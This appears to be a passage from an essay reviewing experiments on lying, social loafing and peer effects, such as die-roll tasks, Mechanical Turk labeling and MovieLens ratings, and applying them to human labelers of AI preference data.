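If a third of the reports are fives, λ is 0.2, which means that one person in five is a liar. The estimate does not count people who roll a one and report a four.

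A developer could apply the same reasoning to preference labels. If software shuffles which answer appears on the left, the better answer will be there about half the time. If a pool of labelers picks the left answer 60 percent of the time, one label in five may come from people who always click left, although the developer couldn't identify them from any single click. Careful readers might also favor whichever answer they read first, so the excess could have an innocent cause. Such innocent causes are less of a problem in experiments with dice.

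### What people do after learning how much others lied

In *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty* (Rauhut, 2013), 240 students in Zurich rolled a die twelve times in each of four paid rounds. Honest reports would have averaged 2.5 Swiss francs per roll, but the students claimed an average of about 3.3. A third of them guessed how often the other nine people in their session had reported each number, and then saw the actual frequencies. Another third guessed but weren't shown the frequencies, and the rest did neither.

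In Rauhut's experiment, the information raised lying only slightly on average, and the increase was not statistically significant. *Lifting the veil of ignorance* (Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, 2015) reports a stronger result from an earlier experiment with 466 people, in which those who learned about others' lies lied more than those who learned nothing. But the average in Rauhut's experiment combined two groups that seemed to move in opposite directions. With the information, lying was more common among students who had underestimated it and less common among those who had overestimated it.

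Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, found the same pattern with 560 participants in Rennes, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Participants clicked on a box to reveal a number and were paid according to the number they then reported. The software recorded the real number, so the experimenters knew who had lied. After each round, some participants learned what share of the other four had been honest. Learning this raised the share of lies from 32 to 34 percent when a report earned up to 60 cents, from 32 to 35 percent when it earned up to 6 euros, and from 20 to 23 percent when it earned up to 24 euros. The first increase was not significant.

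To explain why the average moves so little, Le Maux and colleagues assume that people combine what they have just learned with what they expected to begin with:

$$\hat{\beta}_t = \alpha\,\beta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,r$$

Here β̂ is the share of others a person believes will lie, β is the share who lied in the last round, r is the person's initial expectation, and α is the weight they give to the new information. Suppose that 30 percent lied in the last round and α is 0.5. Someone who initially expected 10 percent now expects 20, and someone who expected 50 now expects 40. If the first person's willingness to lie rises by as much as the second's falls, their average willingness stays the same.

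The table shows the share of lies in both experiments. Rauhut's figures are estimates from the formula above.

| Experiment | What participants believed | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauhut | Others lied less than they did | 12.7% | 25.6% |
| Rauhut | Others lied more than they did | 56.3% | 21.8% |
| Le Maux and colleagues | Others lied less than they did | 13% | 28% |
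| Le Maux and colleagues | Others lied more than they did | 48% | 40% |

These differences may exaggerate how much people's behavior changed. Both experiments sorted people in each round by their beliefs in that round, and the information changed those beliefs. For example, 20 liars might think lying is common while 80 honest people think it is rare. Without information, all the overestimators are liars and all the underestimators are honest. With information, everyone's guess moves close to the truth, and whether it lands just above or just below is mostly luck. Each group then contains about one liar in five. Lying seems to have fallen from 100 to 20 percent among overestimators and risen from 0 to 20 percent among underestimators, although nobody has behaved differently.

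Rauhut's figures fit this explanation well. Underestimators made up between 72 and 84 percent of the students who guessed but saw no information, so the overall share of liars among those students was about 20 to 25 percent. The share was close to that range in both groups that saw information. Rauhut acknowledges that the groups weren't randomly assigned, but doubts that unmeasured factors could explain the whole difference.

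This problem affects two other results from Rennes less. The share of participants who never lied in 20 rounds was 46 percent without information and 31 percent with it, while the share who lied at every opportunity was about 10 percent in both groups. So information seems to have led some people who otherwise wouldn't have lied to lie occasionally. Participants who learned that all four others had lied were also about 6 percentage points more likely to lie in the next round than those who learned that none had. Among participants who received no information, the others' behavior made no significant difference. The 6-point estimate holds participants' stated beliefs constant, so it may leave out some of the effect that works through beliefs.

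### Whether honesty spreads as easily as lying

If people copied honesty as readily as dishonesty, showing labelers examples of honest work would be as effective as hiding examples of cheating. Colzani, Michailidou and Santos-Pinto (2022) tested whether people copy both equally in *Experimental Evidence on the Transmission of Honesty and Dishonesty*, a study of 266 people in Lausanne. Both members of a pair saw the same electronic die roll, and each earned one franc per point they reported. In 83 of the pairs, the second person guessed what the first had reported, learned the actual report, and then made their own.

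Second movers who expected honesty exaggerated their own reports by an average of 0.05 points after seeing an honest report and 2.05 points after seeing a lie. Among those who expected a lie, the averages were 1.5 after an honest report and 2.23 after a lie, a difference that was not significant. Colzani and colleagues conclude that lying is contagious but truth-telling is not.

The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first. With 83 second movers divided among four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of honest examples, and Colzani and colleagues note that the difference did point toward some transmission of honesty. The averages also don't separate imitation from temptation, because the two people in a pair shared a die roll. A person who sees a one has more to gain by lying than a person who sees a five, and in Rennes people lied much more often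 after low numbers. When the first person lied, the roll was probably low, so the second person was tempted too.

### Whether the belief comes before the lie

People who lie more also tend to think that others lie more. As with contributions, their behavior may shape their belief rather than the reverse, and they may also be looking for an excuse to lie.

In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024) tried to change each side separately. In their online game, a computer picked a red or blue card for each participant, who reported its color. A participant who reported blue when the other player reported red won a point at that player's expense. Participants then rated how honest the other player had been, without ever learning the truth.

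In the first experiment, 102 people saw others lie about a quarter of the time, and lied on 23 percent of their own turns. In the second, 108 people saw others lie half the time. They were more suspicious, but lied on only 28 percent of their own turns, not a significant increase. The spread of the results implies a 95 percent range for the difference from about 1 percentage point less lying to 11 points more, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in Rennes.

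A third experiment with 100 people raised the stakes from a penny to 5 pounds per turn. Participants lied more at the higher stakes and became more suspicious of others, even though the others lied no more than before. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that people infer others' behavior from their own. But participants' own lies accounted for only about 15 percent of the rise in suspicion. They may have become more suspicious because they assumed the others were playing for 5 pounds too.

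Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2019), in *It's Not A Lie If You Believe It*, found that people adjust their beliefs about how common lying is to suit a lie they have yet to tell. Participants first guessed whether most people in an earlier session had lied about a die roll, and then rolled a die themselves, with a reward for reporting a five. Those who knew about the second task when they guessed were more likely to believe that lying was widespread, and more likely to lie, than those who didn't.

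This is evidence of reverse causation, but it also supports the idea that beliefs affect lying. Participants who settled on a belief before they had any reason to distort it lied substantially less than everyone else. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest that these people found it hard to change their minds once they could profit. If labelers behave similarly, what they hear about other labelers before they start work may matter more than what they hear after they find a way to cut corners.

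Participants did not distort their beliefs about whether others disapproved of lying. They apparently had no need to, since people who thought most others disapproved still lied about as often as those who had convinced themselves that lying was common. In a follow-up, people who learned that most others had been honest inferred that most disapproved of lying, but people who learned that most disapproved were much less sure that most had been honest. Telling labelers that "our labelers value honesty" may therefore discourage lying less than showing them evidence that other labelers are honest.

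Asking people about others' dishonesty can also affect whether they lie themselves. Böhm, Goerg and Wasserka-Zhurakhovska (2023), in *How Does Unethical Behavior Spread?*, ran an online experiment with 1,351 people. Before reporting a die roll, some participants estimated how dishonest others had been in a different game. Making the estimate increased lying among men but not women. Learning how dishonest the others had actually been increased lying among women but not men, although both changed their beliefs in the same way. The gender difference may not hold in other settings, but a developer who surveys labelers about cheating might encourage some of it.

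### How much people overestimate others' dishonesty

The effect of telling people how often others lie depends on whether they overestimate or underestimate it. In *Beliefs versus Reality*, Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad (2026) combined 31 comparisons from 11 of their own experiments, with more than 8,000 responses. Participants could lie anonymously for personal gain, and also estimated what percentage of others would lie. They overestimated this percentage by an average of 13.6 percentage points. Almost two thirds guessed at least 5 points too high, and only a quarter guessed too low. Participants who had been honest also overestimated it, so people projecting their own dishonesty onto others can't be the whole explanation.

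All of these participants lived in the United States, but Alper, Toribio-Flórez and colleagues also found overestimation in Turkey, Canada and South Africa (*Stronger Conspiracy Beliefs Are Associated With a Stronger Tendency to Act Dishonestly*). Mason, Wiley and Ames found both projection and pessimism in negotiators' expectations of other people's ethics (*From belief to deceit*).

In Zurich, by contrast, at least 70 percent of Rauhut's students underestimated lying at first. The form of the question may explain some of the difference. Rauhut asked how many times each number would appear among the others' 108 reports, and a student who started from the 18 of each that a fair die would produce could easily adjust too little for lying. Asking what percentage of people would lie brings lying to mind. Participants in Rennes overestimated lying by only 4 points on average. We therefore can't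 assume that labelers overestimate one another's dishonesty, and their beliefs about care may be wrong in a different direction from their beliefs about lying.

Martuza and colleagues also tested how people's attitudes change when they learn how honest others are. According to Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, 981 adults took part in one experiment, and the half who read that 70 percent of people are honest in these tests reported more trust in others and less cynicism. In another experiment with 741 managers, those who read the accurate figures were less supportive of surveillance and strict rules at work. The researchers didn't report whether participants then lied less themselves, and Martuza told Dolan that the team had not yet tested whether the information changes organizations' decisions.

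Managers at a labeling company who overestimate cheating may monitor labelers more than the problem warrants. Heavy monitoring might in turn suggest to honest labelers that their colleagues cheat, though none of these experiments tested this.

### An oath that reduced lying more than shirking

One experiment measured lying and shirking in the same task, with workers much like those who label data. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021) asked 1,366 Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin ten times and paid them 10 cents for each head they reported. They first asked half of the workers to swear on their honor to answer truthfully, and all but two of them agreed.

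Jacquemet and colleagues defined shirking as finishing in under 30 seconds, which is barely enough time to flip a coin ten times and enter the result. The fastest of 28 students who tried it, with a coin already in hand, took 27 seconds. The definition misses workers who took longer but also didn't flip the coin. Lying shows up in the distribution of reports, because an honest worker gets ten heads in ten flips only about once in a thousand attempts.

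| Outcome | Without the oath | With the oath |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ten heads | 17.8% | 12.9% |
| Average number of heads reported | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| Finished in under 30 seconds | 42.6% | 40.0% |
| Time spent on the rest of the survey | 214 seconds | 243 seconds |

The oath reduced reports of ten heads by about 27 percent. Shirking fell by 6 percent, which was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the true change in shirking was between a fall of 8 percentage points and a rise of 3, while the true fall in reports of ten heads was probably between 1 and 9 points. These ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't firmly show that the oath affected honesty more than effort, although that is the more likely reading.

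Shirkers also lied more often. Without the oath, 29 percent of them reported ten heads, compared with 9 percent of the slower workers. The oath lowered the figure for shirkers to 24 percent, and more of them reported five, still making the number up but choosing a smaller one.

The oath did make workers somewhat more careful, since those who took it spent about 30 seconds longer on the survey questions that followed. Jacquemet and colleagues speculate that workers thought their answers to those questions mattered, but saw the coin toss as a slow way to produce a random number. Labelers could see a preference comparison as more like the survey questions or more like the coin toss, depending on whether they think anyone uses the result.

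Jacquemet and colleagues also concluded that the oath was unlikely to have worked by changing what people believed about others. If they are right, a developer can use an oath to make labelers somewhat more honest without changing what they believe about other labelers.

Another group of workers reported their coin flips before being asked to swear, and their answer did not affect their pay. About 10 percent refused. Of these, 62 percent had reported ten heads, compared with 13 percent of those who agreed. A similar question might help a developer identify some unreliable work, at least until labelers learned that refusing had consequences.

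### How a false label differs from a false die roll

A person who reports a false five knows the true number and earns more by hiding it, whereas a labeler who picks the longer answer without reading either one has formed no preference to lie about. The labeler saves time but earns the same fee as for any other choice. Such labelers are more like the workers who never flipped the coin, whose behavior the oath changed least, than like those who reported ten heads.

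The die-roll evidence applies more directly to false statements about how the work was done. Labelers who claim hours they didn't work or pass off a chatbot's output as their own know the truth and often earn money by hiding it. It is reasonable to expect that hearing others get away with these lies would influence some labelers. The evidence is weaker for labelers who misreport a preference to steer the model, because no die-roll task includes that motive.

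Even for lies about the work, others' behavior may have only a modest effect. The 6-point increase in Rennes came from information that was precise, recent and true, whereas labelers mostly have rumors. None of these experiments tested whether people shirk more when they believe that others lie, which matters most for a labeler deciding whether to read the next pair of answers.

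## Experiments that varied what paid workers knew of their co-workers

In the late nineteenth century, the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann had people pull a rope or a two-wheeled cart, and found that they pulled less hard in groups than alone. Some of the loss may have come from poor coordination, such as pulling at slightly different moments. But later experimenters allowed for this and still found that people make less effort when they combine their work, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, cites experiments in which people clapped, pumped air, solved mazes or swam in relays, and others in which they evaluated a poem or an editorial, which is closer to comparing two chatbot answers.

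### Loafing, resentment and making up for others

Karau and Williams (1993) combined 78 studies of this kind in *Social Loafing*. On average, working collectively lowered effort by 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical person in a group put in less effort than about 67 percent of people working alone. People loafed less when someone could evaluate their individual contribution and when the task was meaningful to them. They also loafed less when they expected their co-workers to do badly, whereas conditional cooperators give less when they expect less from others.

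In a later review, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021) combined 622 comparisons of individual work and teamwork, with a total sample of about 320,000, and found that teamwork had no overall effect on effort. They included research on effort gains as well as losses, which may be why their average differs from Karau and Williams's. Whether people worked harder or less hard in a team depended especially on whether the team needed their contribution and whether they could compare themselves with others. The meaningfulness of the task made no clear difference. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues review field studies in which people often worked harder in groups than alone.

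Labeling projects seem likely to encourage loafing, because a labeler among hundreds can easily assume that the developer would manage without them, and has nobody to compare themselves with. But preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so a developer could truthfully tell labelers that nobody else will judge the pair in front of them. Asking labelers whether they loaf would probably reveal little, because in Torka and colleagues' analysis, people whose effort had fallen in a team didn't report it, although those whose effort had risen did.

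People can loaf without thinking that anyone else is lazy. Kerr (1983), in *Motivation losses in task-performing groups*, studied how people react to a partner who could contribute but won't. The subjects pumped air to reach a set target, and Shepperd describes four versions of the task:

| Situation | Subject's effort |
|---|---|
| Working alone | High |
| Sharing the task with a capable partner who worked hard | Lower |
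| Sharing the task with a capable partner who shirked | Lower |
| Working separately, beside a capable person who made little effort | High |

Subjects with a hardworking partner apparently left some of the work to that partner. Those with a shirking partner seemed to cut their effort to avoid being exploited, which Kerr called the sucker effect. People who worked separately beside an idler kept pumping hard, so the subjects weren't just copying what they saw. The sucker effect was particularly strong in men. *The Protestant Work Ethic and Group Performance* (2005) reports that it also depended on how much people agreed with the equity principle, that rewards should match contributions.

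A contractor paid for each comparison is more like the person in Kerr's work who worked separately beside an idler, since a colleague's carelessness doesn't reduce the contractor's pay. Kerr's results therefore suggest that contractors may not react much to careless colleagues. Volunteers trying to improve a model together have more reason to feel exploited.

People may also work harder to make up for a weak partner. Williams and Karau (1991), in *Social loafing and social compensation: The effects of expectations of co-worker performance*, predicted that people would do this when they expected co-workers to perform poorly on a meaningful task. In one experiment, an actor posing as a co-worker said how hard he intended to work at thinking up ideas, and in another he described his ability. Participants who expected little from him worked harder when their work was combined with his than when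 each person's work counted separately. This didn't happen when the task seemed unimportant.

People whose partner wouldn't try cut their effort in Kerr's experiment but raised it in one of Williams and Karau's. The task may explain the difference, since Kerr's participants pumped air, and few people care how much air they pump. Someone who cares about a chatbot's medical advice might therefore read more carefully after hearing that other labelers are careless. But it is far harder to make up for 999 idle labelers than for one idle partner.

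### Four experiments with image labelers

In *Wielding Peer Effects in Online Production*, Horton and Zeckhauser (2018) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the contents of photographs, such as the different foods in an elaborate meal. The researchers posed as an ordinary employer, so the workers didn't know they were in an experiment. Workers received a fixed fee of 30 or 40 cents and chose how many labels to write, so more labels meant more work for the same pay.

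In the baseline experiment, the employer showed 93 workers an example of finished work with either nine labels or two. Workers who saw nine labels wrote an average of 4.6, and those who saw two wrote 2.6, counting people who left without labeling anything as zeros. About 30 percent of workers left after seeing the nine-label example, compared with 13 percent after the two-label example. Those who stayed averaged about 6.6 and 3.0 labels, respectively. If the employer paid only the workers who wrote something, each label would have cost about 5 cents with the nine-label example and 10 cents with the two-label example.

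Horton and Zeckhauser warn that pressure from productive peers may also drive workers away. But the workers who left had seen only the employer's example, not a co-worker's work. In the later experiments, workers saw a peer's work only after finishing one image.

The next experiment tested how workers judge a peer. Each of 167 workers labeled an image and then evaluated somebody else's work, which had either 12 specific labels or a single generic one. They advised the employer whether to pay for it, and divided a 9-cent bonus between the other worker and themselves. Of those who saw the 12 labels, 92 percent recommended payment, compared with 50 percent of those who saw the single label. They gave the other worker an average of 4.9 cents for the 12 labels and 3.5 cents for the single one. Workers who had written more labels themselves judged more harshly.

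Horton and Zeckhauser call the rejections and low bonuses punishment, and point out that the peer's low output didn't harm the evaluators. These choices are weaker evidence of resentment than Fehr and Gächter's experiments provide, because the evaluators kept whatever they withheld, while Fehr and Gächter's players gave up money to punish free riders. A worker who recommended rejecting one generic label may also simply have answered the employer's question honestly.

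Horton and Zeckhauser then tested whether evaluating a peer changed the evaluator's own work. They had 275 workers label an image, evaluate a peer who had written either 11 labels or 2, and label another image. On that last image, workers who had evaluated the high-output peer wrote an average of 7.2 labels, compared with 5.0 for those who had evaluated the low-output peer. The difference of 2.2 labels has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.1. It was larger for workers who had written more labels for the first image, rising from about 1.5 for someone who wrote 2 to about 3.8 for someone who wrote 10.

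Every worker evaluated a peer, so comparing the two groups doesn't directly show whether the good example raised output or the bad one lowered it. But we can work out the averages for the first image from the published regression. Workers who saw the low-output peer went from about 4.8 labels to 5.0, while those who saw the high-output peer went from about 4.6 to 7.2, so the good example seems to account for nearly all of the difference. In the Lausanne experiment on lying, by contrast, people seemed to copy dishonesty more readily than honesty.

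The low-output peer may still have had some effect. If the last image was easier to label, or workers had become quicker, output would have risen even if they had seen no peer's work, and that rise could have hidden a discouraging effect. Everyone in a group also evaluated the same piece of work, so the results may depend partly on the two pieces that Horton and Zeckhauser picked. They warn that bad work could spread if workers who see it lower their own output and then tolerate more bad work from others, but there is little sign in their figures that seeing bad work lowered workers' output.

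### Learning what the employer wants

A worker who sees 11 labels may conclude that the employer expects about that many. To rule this out, Horton and Zeckhauser ran the experiment again with 272 workers and instructed them to write exactly 2 labels for each image. The instruction appeared at the start and again above each of the two images. Workers then evaluated a peer who had written either 2 labels or 11.

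Only 155 of 268 workers obeyed the instruction to write two labels for the first image, according to Horton and Zeckhauser's figures, although Horton and Zeckhauser write that nearly all did. Another 75 wrote one label, and 38 wrote three or more. Among the 155, more than 90 percent of those who then evaluated the peer with two labels wrote exactly two again, compared with about 70 percent of those who evaluated the peer with 11. In the first group, 1 percent now wrote three or more, compared with 23 percent in the second. The peer's work made no visible difference among workers who had not obeyed at first.

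Some workers did more than the employer had asked because a peer had done more. Horton and Zeckhauser attribute this to a sense of fairness about relative effort. But a worker might also suspect that an employer who asks for two labels would be pleased with five. The peer's longer list could also have given workers ideas for labels they hadn't thought of. Some may have anchored on the larger number, as people did in the public goods experiment that used random numbers.

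In *The Causes of Peer Effects in Production*, an earlier version of the paper, Horton and Zeckhauser (2016) also say they can't separate a dislike of doing less than others from a dislike of being seen to do less. Their workers had just judged a colleague, so they may have expected a colleague to judge them. The paper cites a study by Mas and Moretti in which supermarket clerks were more productive when highly productive colleagues could see them. Those colleagues had a reason to disapprove of a slow clerk, who leaves more work for others. Labelers working from home have less reason to worry about colleagues' disapproval unless another labeler reviews their work.

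Horton and Zeckhauser also cite one workplace study of honesty, which found that vehicle emissions inspectors quickly adopted the ethical norms of the people they worked with. The inspectors' situation is closer to that of labelers who share an office and hear how colleagues get through their quota than to that of labelers who never meet.

### Output that others can see

Horton and Zeckhauser's experiments show that workers respond to one example of a peer's effort. The experiments didn't measure what workers believed about the workforce as a whole, or test whether a rumor about co-workers' effort or a figure for their average effort would have the same effect. The workers' response isn't conditional cooperation in the strict sense, because the peer's work didn't affect their pay and they weren't producing anything they would share. Their situation may therefore be closer to that of paid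 labelers.

Photograph labeling differs from preference labeling mainly in how much a worker can see of a co-worker's effort. Eleven labels on a photograph obviously took more effort than two. In a preference project, another labeler's record might show that they picked a long sleep plan over a single sentence, but not whether they read either one. To show labelers an example of careful work, a developer would need something more revealing, such as a written reason for the choice.

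Horton and Zeckhauser counted labels and did not measure their accuracy. Workers who compare two answers make one choice per pair, however much effort they put in, so a labeler trying to match a productive colleague might get through more pairs per hour by reading less of each. In Huang and Fu (2013), *Motivating crowds using social facilitation and social transparency*, workers wrote more image labels when they could compare their own with another worker's, and more still when the workers also shared demographic information. That result doesn't show that the labels were better, either.

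This research also comes from an earlier period of annotation, when employers paid people to name objects in photographs because computers did it badly. The experiments date back at least to *Employer Expectations, Peer Effects and Productivity* (2010).

### Beliefs about how many others there are

A labeler can believe that there are many other labelers without believing that they are careless, and the two beliefs could have different effects. Someone who thinks a thousand careful people are working on a project may feel unneeded, while someone who thinks their co-workers are three careless people may feel exploited, or may feel that the project depends on their own work.

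Kinnaird, Dabbish and Kiesler (2012), in *Workflow Transparency in a Microtask Marketplace*, told Mechanical Turk workers how their task fitted into a longer sequence of work involving other people. Workers received a written description, a diagram, both or neither. In a task about identifying charities, the information slightly increased how much extra work people volunteered to do, though the evidence was marginal. In a task about identifying businesses, it significantly increased both volunteering and the quality of the work. The results were weaker among less experienced workers. The information may have motivated workers by showing them that someone would use their work.

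Kinnaird and colleagues varied what workers knew about the sequence, not how careful the other people in it were. An experimenter could instead vary the number of co-workers each worker is shown, to test whether having many co-workers leads to loafing.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. With 90 workers in each of two groups, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations or more, which is roughly the average size of social loafing in Karau and Williams's review.

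Experimenters can randomly assign what workers see, but not what they believe. If workers who believed they had more co-workers did worse work, the belief might have made them loaf. But inattention might also have caused them both to misreport the number of co-workers and to do poor work.

For example, suppose an experimenter tells 100 workers that each has four co-workers. Eighty workers pay attention, get 90 percent of the task right and correctly report four co-workers when the experimenter asks. The other 20 pay little attention, get 60 percent right and answer the question with a random number from 1 to 20, so about 16 of them report more than four. The workers who report more than four will then be right 60 percent of the time and the rest 89 percent, although nobody's belief about the size of the group affected their work.

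An experimenter could check for inattention by asking about something else on the same screen, such as the deadline. If workers who get the deadline wrong also do worse work, inattention is a likely explanation. The same problem would affect a survey that asked labelers how careful their colleagues are and compared the answers with the quality of the labelers' own work.

### Group pay and social appeals

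A developer could pay labelers a shared bonus instead of separate fees, but each labeler would then gain little from their own care. If ten labelers share a bonus equally, a labeler whose extra care adds 10 cents to it gets back only 1 cent. In public goods terms, the marginal per capita return is 0.1.

*Effort And Performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which group members who shared the outcome but couldn't communicate made significantly less effort than individuals. Groups that could communicate did better than groups that couldn't. Labelers on large projects often can't talk to one another, so group pay would put them in the same position as the groups that did worse.

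Contractors paid separate fees lose nothing when a colleague clicks at random. If they shared a bonus, they would be in the position of Kerr's subjects whose partner shirked on a shared task. A developer who introduced group pay to encourage cooperation might therefore give careful labelers a reason to resent careless ones.

Social appeals without money don't seem reliable either. In an experiment by Shaw and colleagues, none of the purely social or psychological treatments significantly affected crowd workers' performance, according to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Two payment schemes did improve performance, and both gave workers a reason to think about how their peers would answer. A worker can predict a peer's answer without having any view on how hard the peer works, so this result concerns beliefs about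 peers' answers rather than their effort.

### Expecting a co-worker to read the answer

Workers may take more care just because a co-worker will see their work. In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) had pairs of Mechanical Turk workers answer the same question separately, see each other's answers, discuss them for two minutes and then submit final answers. Other workers answered alone. The pairs' first answers show how people worked when they knew a partner was about to read what they wrote.

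All workers in Ho and Yin's experiments knew that they would do four tasks alone and two with a partner, but not in what order. This made it less likely that people who disliked discussion would drop out of only one group. Ho and Yin compared workers who began with a partner and workers who began alone on their first two tasks. They used three kinds of task, with between 250 and 388 workers on each. The table gives the average time workers spent reaching their own answer.

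| Task | Working alone | Before discussion with a partner | Were answers before discussion significantly more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling huskies from malamutes | 16.3 seconds | 21.4 seconds | No |
| Reading license plates | 23.6 seconds | 26.1 seconds | No |
| Transcribing speech | 55.9 seconds | 59.9 seconds | Yes |

Workers spent significantly longer only on the dogs, and their accuracy there didn't improve significantly. Their accuracy improved on the transcriptions, but the increase in time there could easily have been chance. Time is therefore an imperfect measure of care, and a developer who found labelers spending 30 percent longer on each pair couldn't conclude that their choices were better.

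Workers earned 60 cents plus 10 cents for each correct final answer, and nothing for the answer they gave before the discussion, so they could have guessed and let their partner do the work. The extra time they spent on the dogs suggests that, on average, they tried harder instead, perhaps because they didn't want to look careless to the person they were about to talk to. Ho and Yin never varied how careful the partner was, so their experiment shows how people respond to having an audience, not how they respond to a careless colleague.

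The discussion itself improved accuracy in all three tasks, and Ho and Yin conclude that it mattered more than social pressure. When people worked alone, the majority label was wrong on about 20 percent of the dog pictures, even with many labels for each picture. After discussion, this fell to about 10 percent. Most of the errors in the majority labels from people working alone were mistakes the workers shared. Extra labels can't correct shared mistakes, but discussion exposed some of them.

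Discussion is riskier when the question has no correct answer. Two people who disagree about a dog's breed can check the shape of its ears. If they disagree about which sleep advice is more useful, one may persuade the other even though neither was wrong, and the developer then loses evidence of a real difference in taste. Two labelers could also use the conversation to agree on a shortcut.

The gains from discussion didn't carry over to later solo work, in which workers who had discussed their opening tasks were no more accurate than the others. In a further experiment on judging the nutritional content of food, later solo work improved only if experts had given feedback after the discussion and the new tasks drew on related concepts. Ho and Yin attribute that improvement to the feedback.

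## Field experiments with volunteers who rate, tag and classify

The paid workers in those experiments had no use for the labels they produced. Volunteers who rate films on a recommendation site get to use the resulting recommendations, so they are more like people who rate the answers of a chatbot they use.

### A film recommender as a shared model

MovieLens is a free site run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. Members rate films they have seen on a scale from half a star to five stars. The software uses ratings from members with similar tastes to predict which unseen films each member will like. By April 2006, just over 100,000 members had supplied more than 13 million ratings.

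Each rating gives the software data about a member's taste, which improves that member's own recommendations and adds to the data behind everyone else's. Chen, Harper and colleagues (2010), in *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*, call rating an "impure public good" because some of the benefit is private. Members rate too little. More than a fifth of the films had fewer than 40 ratings, which is not enough for accurate predictions.

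A shared reward model also pools many people's judgments, most of which have no correct answer. The main difference is that people benefit less from their own ratings. A MovieLens member who rates more films gets recommendations suited to their taste, but a reward model usually gives an answer the same score for everyone, so a chatbot user gains almost nothing by rating one.

Chen and colleagues assume that rating films improves a member's own recommendations by the same amount no matter how many films others rate. If so, a member who cared only about good recommendations would have no reason to react to news about how many films others had rated.

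### What members did when they learned the median

In June 2005, Chen and colleagues tested whether members react. They invited 1,966 randomly chosen members who had logged in within the past year and rated at least 30 films, and 398 agreed to take part. Participants had rated 495 films on average, compared with 113 across the whole site.

Each member received an email newsletter. For 134 members, it gave the number of films they had rated and the median for people who had joined at about the same time. A control group of another 134 read only about their own ratings in one genre, such as how many comedies they had rated. All the newsletters had the same links for rating popular films, rating rare ones, inviting a friend and adding to the film database.

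The table shows the average number of films each member rated in the month before and the month after. The last column shows the change among control members in the same position.

| Position | Month before | Month after | Change | Change in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 4.2 | 26.4 | +22.2 | −0.3 |
| Around the median | 3.0 | 11.7 | +8.7 | −9.9 |
| Above the median | 50.0 | 19.0 | −31.0 | −7.5 |

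Members below the median rated 530 percent more films than before, and members above it rated 62 percent fewer. Some of this change could have happened without the newsletter, since people tend to have a more ordinary month after an unusually busy one. The control group shows how much of the change would have happened anyway.

Allowing for the control group, the rise among members below the median was 22.5 films per member, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The fall among members above the median exceeded the fall in the control group by 23.5 films, but members varied so widely that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

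The entire drop came from above-median members who had joined within the previous 24 weeks, a group of only about 15 people. They rated 108 fewer films each, while longer-standing members above the median rated 15 more or about the same number as before. New members of the control group also slowed down, so some of the new above-median members may have finished entering the films they had seen before they joined.

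Across the three positions, members who learned the median averaged about 19 films in both months, while the control group's average fell from 18 to 12. The information therefore seems to have prevented a decline in activity more than it increased activity.

### Cooperation, conformity or competition

Conditional cooperators should rate more films if they learn that others rate more than they had thought. Testing this requires knowing what members believed beforehand. Chen and colleagues asked members how they thought they compared with others, but grouped them by actual position in the main results. Suppose a member with 100 ratings thinks the median is 400 and learns that it is 200. The member is below the median but has learned that others contribute less than expected, so a conditional cooperator would rate fewer films. The group below the median may include such members and others who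 had expected a median lower than the true one.

Chen and colleagues favor a mixture of conformity and competition. Conformity draws people toward the median, while competition makes everyone want to rate more. Both motives therefore lead people below the median to rate more, but they conflict for people above it, which would explain why the rise was much clearer than the fall. In a later survey, the least competitive members above the median had reduced their number of ratings the most, and the most competitive had slightly increased theirs. But the survey measured competitiveness with a single question about whether achievement gets people further than popularity, and someone could easily agree with that without being competitive.

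The wording may have mattered too. Members read an invitation to rate more films right after learning that they had rated fewer than the median. The control group's links had a different introduction, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the comparison.

The experiment also measured the number of ratings but not their quality. Members typically took about 9 seconds to rate a popular film, and those trying to catch up with the median could have rated films they barely remembered. The result is good evidence that volunteers do more when they learn they have done less than others, but it doesn't show that they take more care.

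A third group of 130 members learned how much benefit they got from the site compared with the average. Members above the average made 94 percent of this group's updates to the film database. Updating takes about 90 seconds per entry and mainly helps other people, so Chen and colleagues interpret this difference as a dislike of unequal outcomes. But they did not randomly assign members to be above or below the average, and people who get more out of a site may be more willing to help maintain it regardless of what they read in a newsletter.

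### Telling volunteers that they are needed

Volunteers may also hold back because they think others will do the work. Kraut and Resnick, in *Encouraging contribution to online communities*, give the example of professors who leave errors in Wikipedia because they believe many other people could easily fix them. One remedy is to tell volunteers that nobody else can contribute what they can.

*Mining Social Theory to Build Member-Maintained Communities* (Cosley, 2005) describes an experiment that Beenen and colleagues ran on MovieLens in 2004. Every member in the experiment read that the researchers had specially chosen them. Some read that people with unusual tastes were especially valuable to the site, and saw three films they had rated that few others had. The rest read that people with typical tastes were especially valuable, and saw three widely rated films. The first group gave 18 percent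 more ratings than the second. Both groups received a compliment and a list of films, so the difference probably came from the reason members were given for their value. Beenen and colleagues also found that members contributed more when they had specific, challenging goals.

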